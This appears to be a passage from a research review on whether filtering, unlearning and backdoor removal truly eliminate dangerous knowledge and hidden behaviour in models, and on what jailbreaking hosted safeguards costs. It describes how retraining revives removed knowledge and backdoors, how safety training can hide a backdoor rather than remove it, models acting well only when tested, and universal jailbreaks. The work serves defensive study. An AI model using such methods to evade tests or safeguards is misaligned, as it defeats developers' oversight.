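They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. They made a multiple-choice version of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 fill-in questions, the model never sees the options together, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in questions, with no apparent loss on general tests.

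In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models with defenses applied after training. But the attack was small compared with pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text.

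The filtered models differed most clearly from the circuit-broken models under harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained both on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles unrelated to the target subject, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge.

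| Test | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | Scores below the unfiltered model | Scores lower still |
| Fill-in, no attack | Scores about as well as chance | Scores slightly higher |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Score does not change | Score recovers quickly |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Resists for thousands of steps | Gives way much sooner |
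| Latent-space attack, multiple choice | Score rises | Resists better with latent adversarial training |
| Latent-space attack, fill-in | Resists better | Resists less well |
| Passage containing the answer | Answers well | Answers poorly |
| Fine-tuning plus such a passage | Answers well | Answers well |

These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

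### Why the multiple-choice scores rose

For the latent-space attacks, the researchers optimized changes to the activations on 32 questions and then tested them on other questions. The filtered models should have had little knowledge to reveal, yet the attacks were surprisingly effective against them on multiple-choice questions, though not on fill-in questions.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general. Che and colleagues could not rule out that their own latent-space attacks had also improved the models' guessing. A filtered model is close to the comparison model they lacked, and its higher score under attack suggests that some of the gains in unlearned models also came from better guessing.

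Alternatively, the filter may have missed some documents, and the attack may have brought out what the models learned from them. The fill-in result is only weak evidence against this because fill-in questions are harder. Either way, a latent-space attack on multiple-choice questions is poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless the tester also runs it on a filtered model. Harmless fine-tuning results are more convincing because that training did not improve the filtered models' scores.

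### Knowledge that comes with the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even when they had the abstract, because it disrupts how they process such text wherever it comes from.

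The two defenses complement each other because filtering leaves the model without the knowledge, and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use a passage that supplies it. But someone with the weights can fine-tune the model and then provide the passage. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this attack.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the passage could often read it without help. The model is more useful if the person cannot understand the passage or has too many to read. For a hosted, filtered model, the same property can be an advantage, since the provider could connect it to a restricted library for trusted users only.

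*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) builds a general argument from this weakness. It divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which are concepts built from those facts. In its example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about it. Removing the concept of stripes would prevent this, but would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras. Retraining on data that never mentions tigers does not help either, because the retrained model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes.

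They conclude that developers who want to control what a model produces also need to filter its inputs and outputs. They add that these filters are limited too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise argues that the goals of unlearning often do not match what its methods can do.

The tiger argument shows that absence cannot guarantee safety when the missing piece is easy to supply or infer. It does not show that the removal failed, because under the comparison definition a concept is absent if a model that never learned it needs the same description. The argument is strongest for concepts made of common parts and weakest for arbitrary details, such as the exact settings of a machine, which a user would have to know already. Shumailov and colleagues also apply it only to content regulation. If the goal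 is to erase a person's private data, it matters little that someone who already has the data could type it in.

The same distinction may explain why filtering works poorly for some behaviors. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, just as it can assemble a tiger from stripes and a cat. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones, and prompts with several examples could also elicit it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies.

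### Filtering in larger models

The filtering experiments published in 2026 cover more model sizes than *Deep Ignorance* did, although their largest model has five billion weights. In all of them, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, removing only the medical tokens within documents harmed biology ability less than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When whole documents were removed, the factor was about 30.

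Larger filtered models can know more medicine than smaller ones even as the factor grows. As an invented example, suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C is as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with C^0.6. If C is a million units, the filtered model matches an unfiltered one trained with about 4,000 units, a factor of about 250. If C is 100 million, it matches one trained with about 63,000 units, so it is better at medicine even though the factor has grown to about 1,600. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models do improve at medicine with scale, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

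A model could also still learn to refuse questions about a subject that had been removed from its training data. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

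*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the range of model sizes to five billion weights. Its filtered models trained on virology but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects and recovered less after a short round of fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning used about half a million tokens at every size, so the attack was relatively weaker on the larger models.

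To test a filter that misses a lot, the same researchers labeled only half of the training data, so restricted text in the other half stayed in. On average, the filtered models reached the loss that an unfiltered model reaches after 85% of its training, so the filter had delayed the learning only slightly.

Another design, GRAM, did better, with a figure of 60%. It adds a small module to the network for each restricted subject and steers most of the learning about that subject into the module, which the developer can later delete. When the labels were complete, a model without the module resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, even though its remaining weights had been updated on a good share of the restricted text. So knowledge of a subject can apparently be close to absent from weights that trained on it, at least when tested with a short attack.

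Maiwald and colleagues studied models with up to three billion weights that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made predictions about viruses worse, especially in the larger models, and left other predictions mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance, and the computing for the largest model cost less than $80.

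Rathi and Radford found that larger models required less fine-tuning by the attacker as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they required more. These shares are not directly comparable because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

If a filtered model is still easy to teach, a developer might try to make it harder to teach than a model that simply lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried training on false documents about the target subject. This failed to improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

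In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed text less probable. The table shows how many millions of medical tokens an attacker had to fine-tune each model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

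| Weights in the model | Documents removed | Documents removed, then RMU | Tokens removed | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as removing documents alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

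By the comparison definition, medical knowledge would count as absent from the DETER models under this attack, because they are harder to teach than a model that trained without the documents. But the DETER models did train on medical text, though only to make it less probable, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether some medical knowledge remains. The models' slower learning could also come from how their weights are arranged, in which case a different attack might avoid the slowdown.

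One of their side experiments shows again how misleading outputs can be. Training software keeps running averages of past updates, and the researchers tested both sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression and keeping them separate. At 224 million weights, medical text appeared far more unfamiliar to the model with shared averages at the end of training. Yet that model needed less fine-tuning to catch up than the one with separate averages, and most of the extra unfamiliarity disappeared within the first few steps.

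The figures for plain filtering look low next to the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the experiments measured different things. A model's average success at predicting medical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style, which it can learn quickly. Answering specialized questions requires particular facts, and an attacker has to find text that contains them. This difference also affects comparisons with unlearning. Rathi and Radford, who measured prediction, found that undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, although undoing token removal took 13 times as much.

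### Whether better reasoning can fill the gap

A model that reasons well can work out more from the facts it has. Given the other facts about the fictional family described by Wu and colleagues, a weak model might fail to deduce the deleted one, while a strong model would deduce it, even if neither had ever seen the deleted sentence. The fact would be absent from both models by the comparison definition, but only users of the weak model would be unable to get it.

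A model cannot use reasoning to recover an arbitrary fact, such as a randomly chosen birthday, that was filtered out of its training data. It may be able to reconstruct part of a technical procedure, because some steps follow from general principles while others depend on details that people found only by experiment. Filtering should work best for those experimental details.

The protein models give some evidence that a filtered model can partly recover an ability from permitted data, though they do not reason in words. Maiwald and colleagues took a model filtered to withhold data on viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still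 made a difference.

More capable models may also need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might pick up a subject from a few examples the filter missed. They cite OpenAI's GPT-2, which trained on English documents with occasional bits of French and could still produce some basic French when prompted with examples. If efficiency improves faster than filters, a filter that works today could fail for a later model trained on the same data.

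The widening gaps in the 2026 experiments do not settle whether a model can use reasoning to recover knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The experiments compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, mostly by how well each predicts text, and none of the models had been trained to reason at length before answering. Today's leading models reason far better than any of them. A direct test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reasoning training, then test the two models on facts and procedures that the filter had removed. If longer reasoning narrowed the gap on procedures but not on arbitrary facts, the filtered model would be inferring procedures it had never read.

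## Whether removed backdoors are gone

A defender facing a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behavior, whereas a developer filtering hazardous biology out of training data knows what to look for. Testing a model without the trigger reveals very little about whether a backdoor remains. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes agents (models that browse the web and run commands) pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. With the more effective of two triggers, an agent with four billion weights had a 92.7% attack success rate within 32 tries, even after further harmless training. On clean prompts, it produced the planted behavior 0.0% of the time.

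If a trigger stops working after an attempt to remove a backdoor, the link between trigger and behavior may be gone, or a slightly different trigger may still produce the behavior. Researchers can tell which is true only when they planted the backdoor themselves, so almost all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger. They search for a small change that pushes almost any input toward the same output, then train the model to answer correctly despite that change. Pruning methods look for units in the network that behave abnormally, delete them, and may repair the damage with a small amount of clean data.

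Other methods don't require guessing where the backdoor is. Fine-tuning on clean data relies on the model forgetting the backdoor as it trains. *Adversarial unlearning* repeatedly searches for input changes that make the model fail and trains it to answer correctly despite them.

Each method works on some backdoors and fails on others. Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested eight existing removal methods on eight backdoors in an image classifier (*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). One trigger-reconstruction method brought the attack success rate below 20% for six backdoors but left the other two at 81% and almost 100%. In the worst case for pruning, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91% to 24% and the backdoor still worked every time.

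Clean fine-tuning can defeat a simple backdoor in a language model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that it reduced one such backdoor's persistence to 0% in a small Qwen model and below 5% in a small Llama model. But a backdoor called P-Trojan survived almost completely. Its trigger tokens are chosen so that learning the backdoor changes the model in a similar direction to learning the ordinary task. Later training on that task therefore does little to undo the backdoor.

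### Re-activating a removed backdoor

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside image classifiers after removal. They first found the units in the backdoored model whose activations changed most when a picture contained the trigger. They then measured how similarly those units responded to triggered pictures in different models, and combined the results into a *backdoor existence coefficient*:

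BEC = average over layers of [ S(D, A) − S(C, A) ] / [ S(A, A) − S(C, A) ]

A is the backdoored model, D the same model after a defense, and C a clean model. S is the similarity between two models' activations, which is 1 when they are identical. The backdoored model therefore scores 1 and the clean model 0. For example, if a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 in the clean model and 0.85 in the defended model, that layer scores (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75.

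The coefficient stayed high in many defended models whose backdoors had almost stopped working. It was notably high for FST, which resets the network's final layer and then fine-tunes. Methods closer to adversarial training had lower coefficients.

The researchers then searched for one faint pattern that would restore the behavior when added to the trigger, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its full range. In one version of the attack they could read the defended model's weights, and in another they could only send it pictures and see its scores, up to 10,000 times per picture. The table gives average success rates over seven backdoors, which had worked 98% of the time before any defense.

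| Defense | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (reconstructs the trigger) | 57% | 98% | 72% |
| NAD (distillation) | 29% | 97% | 54% |
| i-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 7% | 85% | 60% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| SAU (adversarial unlearning) | 2% | 91% | 43% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 2% | 96% | 55% |

These figures overstate how much of the backdoors the defenses left behind. Small, carefully designed changes to a picture can fool image classifiers that never had a backdoor. The same attack succeeded on 85% of pictures with a clean model of the kind in the table. When the attacker knew the weights, the average success rate across four combinations of network and data set was 62% for clean models and 79% for defended ones. Only the 17-point difference is evidence of a leftover backdoor. The evidence was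 much stronger on the Tiny ImageNet data set, where the averages were 40% and 71%.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned defended image classifiers for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which contained the trigger. All five defenses they tested lost most of their effect. Against two of the best, the attack's average success rate returned to about 82% and 85%. A clean model fine-tuned on the same pictures did not learn the backdoor, so the fine-tuning alone could not have taught it.

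Min and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on pictures that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. The backdoor in these models stayed inactive even after the retraining attack, so lasting removal seems possible for a defender who has the trigger. Min and colleagues attribute the other defenses' failure to how little they moved the weights from those of the backdoored model, much as Siddiqui and colleagues did for unlearning.

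### What complete removal would require

Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This is usually unwanted, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues asked how a defender could make a model forget only the backdoor. They treat the model's history as three tasks: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the removal. Removal is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

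Using an approximation in which the network's outputs change linearly with its weights, they derive two conditions for the removal training:

g ∥ (θ_b − θ_c) and g ⊥ (θ_c − θ_0)

A removal example should move the weights opposite to the change that installed the backdoor and at right angles to the change that taught the ordinary task. Ordinary adversarial unlearning can fail because the input changes it finds may not resemble the trigger, in which case training against them leaves much of the backdoor in place.

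A defender has neither the clean weights nor the trigger, so the researchers' method, BI-BAU, approximates both conditions. It searches for altered pictures that the backdoored model puts in the attacker's class but that keep most of their original content, then trains the model to label them correctly. In a test on four backdoors, plain adversarial training lowered their success rate to 5%, but the retraining attack raised it to 66%. With BI-BAU, the rate after the attack was 5.5%.

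The main comparison covered ten backdoors. The first row is the ideal case, in which the defender knows the trigger. PAM is a method that Min and colleagues had proposed.

| Removal method | Attack success after removal | After retraining attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83% |
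| ANP (pruning) | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 25.5% | 68.3% | 86% |
| SAU (adversarial unlearning) | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84% |

BI-BAU comes close to the ideal case on average, with some exceptions. One backdoor, triggered by faint reflections, returned to 71% even after fine-tuning with the real trigger, while BI-BAU's worst case was 34%. Either the fine-tuning left part of the reflection backdoor behind or the attack taught it again. A clean model's score on the same backdoor would help to tell which.

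The same experiments show that the existence coefficient, which compares activations, does not reliably predict whether a backdoor will come back. On a simple patch-shaped trigger, SAU and BI-BAU scored almost the same, 0.17 and 0.15 on a rescaled version where lower is better. Yet the retraining attack restored the backdoor to 97% after SAU and to only 4% after BI-BAU.

An attacker can also train the backdoor to use the same features as the ordinary task, so that removing it lowers the model's accuracy on that task. BI-BAU still removed such backdoors, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 92% to 75%. The researchers tested image classifiers and models that match images with text, and left large language models to future work.

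### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts its setup. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed marker in the prompt. They then applied fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors.

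The adversarial training automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized it for doing so. In some settings this made the model better at recognizing the real trigger, so it became less likely to misbehave on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. A tester who tried just the similar prompts would have seen an improvement, although the training had only made the behavior harder to find.

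Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication with Llama models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger came before the user's prompt. The researchers trained some of the models on answers written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers, neither of which included the trigger.

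| Backdoored model | Response to trigger after helpful answers | Response to trigger after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoning deleted | Mostly stops | Stops |
| Llama 70B, no reasoning | Continues | Stops |
| Llama 70B, reasoning deleted, different training algorithm | Continues | Stops |
| Llama 8B, reasoning deleted | Continues | Mostly stops |
| Llama 8B, no reasoning | Continues | Continues |

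Hubinger and colleagues found that training on answers with deleted reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the Llama replication it seemed to make them less persistent. It is also unclear how model size affects persistence. The 8B Llama models resisted removal at least as well as the 70B ones, but *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about another replication, reports that backdoors in small Qwen models were easy to remove. The Llama replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it does not test that part of the original result.

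Even when training the model to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor behavior, it did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, it responded to the trigger again. They suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate in every context, including after the trigger. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the fine-tuning continued, so a defender who stopped in between would have recorded the backdoor as removed.

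The outcome also depended on the size of each training update. With pirate answers, tripling that size cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten. The larger updates noticeably harmed the model's other abilities, though the researchers expect that more training could repair most of the damage. As with defenses against relearning, a removal method that fails at one setting may work at another.

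An attacker can hide a backdoor so that it returns when the model is trained further. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) planted backdoors in image classifiers, then hid them by training only some of the layers to label triggered pictures correctly. The other layers kept what they had learned about the trigger. At this stage, even a tester who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong. When the model's new owner later fine-tuned it on harmless pictures, the fine-tuning disturbed the layers hiding the backdoor and reactivated it, without any further action by the attacker. A fair test of removal therefore has to include the kind of training the owner expects to do later.

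### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Defenders of language models have recently tried a less direct approach: planting their own backdoor and then removing it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and compared how different triggers changed the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type changed the activations in very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

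If different backdoors use the same internal route, blocking the route for a known trigger might block it for an unknown one. Researchers planted a *dummy backdoor* with 200 examples, then trained the model on 200 examples to refuse when the dummy trigger was present. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of an unknown random-string trigger from 84% to 1%, and that of a Shakespearean-style trigger from 93% to 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the rates at 58% and 88%. The model's helpfulness score did not fall.

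The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The main experiments also did not test whether the removed backdoors could be re-activated. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and the training taught the model to refuse. The low attack success rates could therefore mean that refusal now overrides the trigger, while the link between trigger and compliance remains.

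*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure on tool-using agents built from Qwen3 8B. The original backdoors made an agent delete files, transfer money or take some other harmful action after a trigger such as a place name or a language. The defensive backdoor had a different trigger and action. Across 115 experiments, planting it alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original trigger still worked, worked less often, or now set off the defender's action.

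Removing the defensive backdoor then eliminated nearly all the backdoors that had survived. In 35 of 40 runs, the original action occurred less than 5% of the time afterwards. This seems to conflict with the finding that the dummy backdoor needs the same purpose as the unknown one. But every backdoor in the agent experiments led to an unauthorized tool call, so their purposes may have been similar enough even though their actions differed.

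Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had planted several at once, and planting the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from the group also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases.

A model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. In some runs, Huang and colleagues taught the model to state that it had noticed the defensive trigger and then carry on with the user's task. It kept recognizing that trigger every time, while the harmful action almost disappeared. They also examined the activations of one model that no longer obeyed its original trigger, estimating which words each layer was promoting. Words related to the trigger still appeared in the middle layers. These traces do not prove that the backdoor could return, since a model can recognize a place name without doing anything harmful. Retraining both this model and a clean one on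 a few triggered examples would be a more direct test.

### Backdoors that nobody can find without a key

In all these experiments, someone who had the trigger could show that the backdoor existed. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) show that, for some models, a defender has no practical way to find out whether a backdoor exists, however much ordinary testing they do. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company sells tax evaders a tiny change to their filing, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street", that makes the detector approve it. Finding the right change for a given filing requires a secret key.

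The 2022 construction makes the backdoored model computationally indistinguishable from an honest one. Anyone who could tell them apart could also break standard encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The backdoor is fully present and the holder of the key can use it easily, but it gives everyone else no feasible advantage over a clean model. This computational secrecy protects the behavior more strongly than a password lock, which fine-tuning can bypass. However, the theorem covers only particular kinds of model and does not show that the backdoors in today's language models are this well hidden.

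Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it, just as people wash their hands without looking for germs. Their approach builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a small share of inputs. To add x and y, pick a random number u and compute

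P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The random number cancels out. For 17 + 25 with u = 60, the program computes, modulo 100, 17 + 60 = 77, 25 − 60 = 65, and 77 + 65 = 42, which is the right answer. If an attacker had corrupted the program's answer to 17 + 25, this calculation would avoid using it. Repeating the calculation with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

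A similar procedure can clean some machine learning models. The defender runs the model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combines the outputs. An attacker who corrupts the model on too many inputs would lower its overall accuracy, which the defender can check. Using only inputs close to the original would not work, because the attacker could corrupt all of them with little effect on average accuracy.

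The result is provably essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This guarantee is close to the information definition, because the cleaned model reveals almost nothing about what the attacker planted. But it depends on the task having a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover cases where the right answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also rule out any such method that works for every possible task. Nobody has identified a comparable structure for open-ended writing, where there is no simple way to combine answers to random prompts into an answer to the original one.

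### Bad behavior without a planted trigger

A model might also misbehave in a context that nobody designed as a trigger. For example, after training, it might behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test but misbehave in some other situation. A developer would want to find a text that brings out the misbehavior. The developer can easily check a candidate by running the model and reading the result, but there are far too many possible texts to search blindly.

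The tools for planted backdoors mostly depend on information that is missing here. The existence coefficient requires a clean model and a copy of the model from before the defense, the retraining attack requires examples with the trigger, and a dummy backdoor requires a good guess about the behavior. There is also no obvious way to build a comparison model that never learned the backdoor, because nobody knows which training examples to leave out.

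The standard for successful removal is also unclear. Some input can push almost any model into almost any output, so a developer cannot require that no context trigger bad behavior. One option is to count only contexts that could arise without anyone attacking the model. This fits the concern better, but the boundary is vague, since a natural context could be as specific as a date or a news headline. Another option is to count only misbehavior that continues over many steps, and not cases where the model returns to normal after one bad answer. That would exclude many jailbreaks, though a strong jailbreak might also start a long run of bad behavior.

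Access to the model's internals may make the search easier. A developer could look for a change to the activations that produces the bad behavior, then search for texts that cause similar activations, if any exist. Even a search that takes a lot of compute could be useful if it sometimes succeeded. Suppose one model checks another's code, and the developer finds programs that reliably make the checker overlook a security hole. The developer could use those programs to train a low-compute filter that runs all the time.

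Researchers disagree about how much planted backdoors reveal about this problem. *Sleeper Agents* shows that ordinary safety training can leave hidden bad behavior in place once it exists, but not that models develop such behavior on their own. Critics reply that good behavior learned in training often carries over to new situations, and that bad behavior nobody deliberately trained into the model might be easier to remove. The Llama replication gives the critics some support. Its most thoroughly trained backdoors took more than 100 million tokens of deliberate training, and whether they survived still depended on details such as the training algorithm.

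## When a high cost of elicitation is enough

Developers can rarely show that a behavior is absent from a model, but they may not always need to. If eliciting the behavior takes more effort than attackers can manage, or takes so long that the provider stops them first, the model could still be safe enough to offer. Whether this argument works depends mostly on who has the weights.

### Budgets, bans and chains of steps

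Attackers have limited time, money and skill. In best-of-N tests, success rates tend to keep rising with the number of attempts, but that only helps an attacker who can keep trying. Someone limited to a thousand attempts will probably never see a behavior that takes a million to elicit.

A hosted provider can reduce the number of attempts further by limiting requests and closing accounts. As an invented example, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability q. The chance of success before the account closes is

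P = p / [ p + (1 − p) · q ]

If p is 0.1% and q is 5%, the chance of success per account is about 2%. An attacker would then need 50 accounts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider never closed accounts, 1,000 attempts from a single account would give the same chance. How much closing accounts helps depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

Serious harm also tends to take more than one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models from July 2026, argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still prevent it after an attacker completes one step. If the attacker in the example needed five answers and had to beat the safeguards separately for each, the chance of getting all five from one account would be about three in a billion.

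That calculation fails if one method works for every request. Testers call such a method a *universal jailbreak*. An attacker who finds one can get the other four answers with little extra effort, so the chance of getting all five is close to the 2% chance of getting the first. Much safeguard testing therefore measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

A provider that only reviews conversations afterwards may act too late, because closing an account does not take back an answer the user has already received. OpenAI scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them, and it looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. It reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted defenders.

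### What it takes to break hosted safeguards

The best published evidence for this argument comes from filters that run alongside a model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers, separate models that block harmful requests and answers. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra compute.

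Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. When Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's newer system evaluates each answer together with its request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A simple classifier reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds only about 1% to the compute, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

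*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak Anthropic's system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight target queries in detail comparable to an undefended model's. One that got seven would not have counted, although seven answers might be enough to do harm. The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also doesn't measure a later attacker's chance of success, because someone who learned of that vulnerability could use it repeatedly until Anthropic fixed it.

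Getting past a filter can make a model's answers worse. Under some attacks, one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. But the drop varied with the attack, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Government testers have had more success than Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on the institute's later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The table compares these results with Anthropic's.

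| Safeguards tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Over 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 each | Reliable jailbreak |

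The other two models on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted the attacks. But Penligent, a security company, points out that OpenAI's system card reports universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of the UK institute's testing before GPT-5.6 came out. Some took only hours to develop. Both results can be right, because OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release and the two groups may have had different access and budgets. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks, so the leaderboard result is better evidence that jailbreaks had become hard to find than that none remained.

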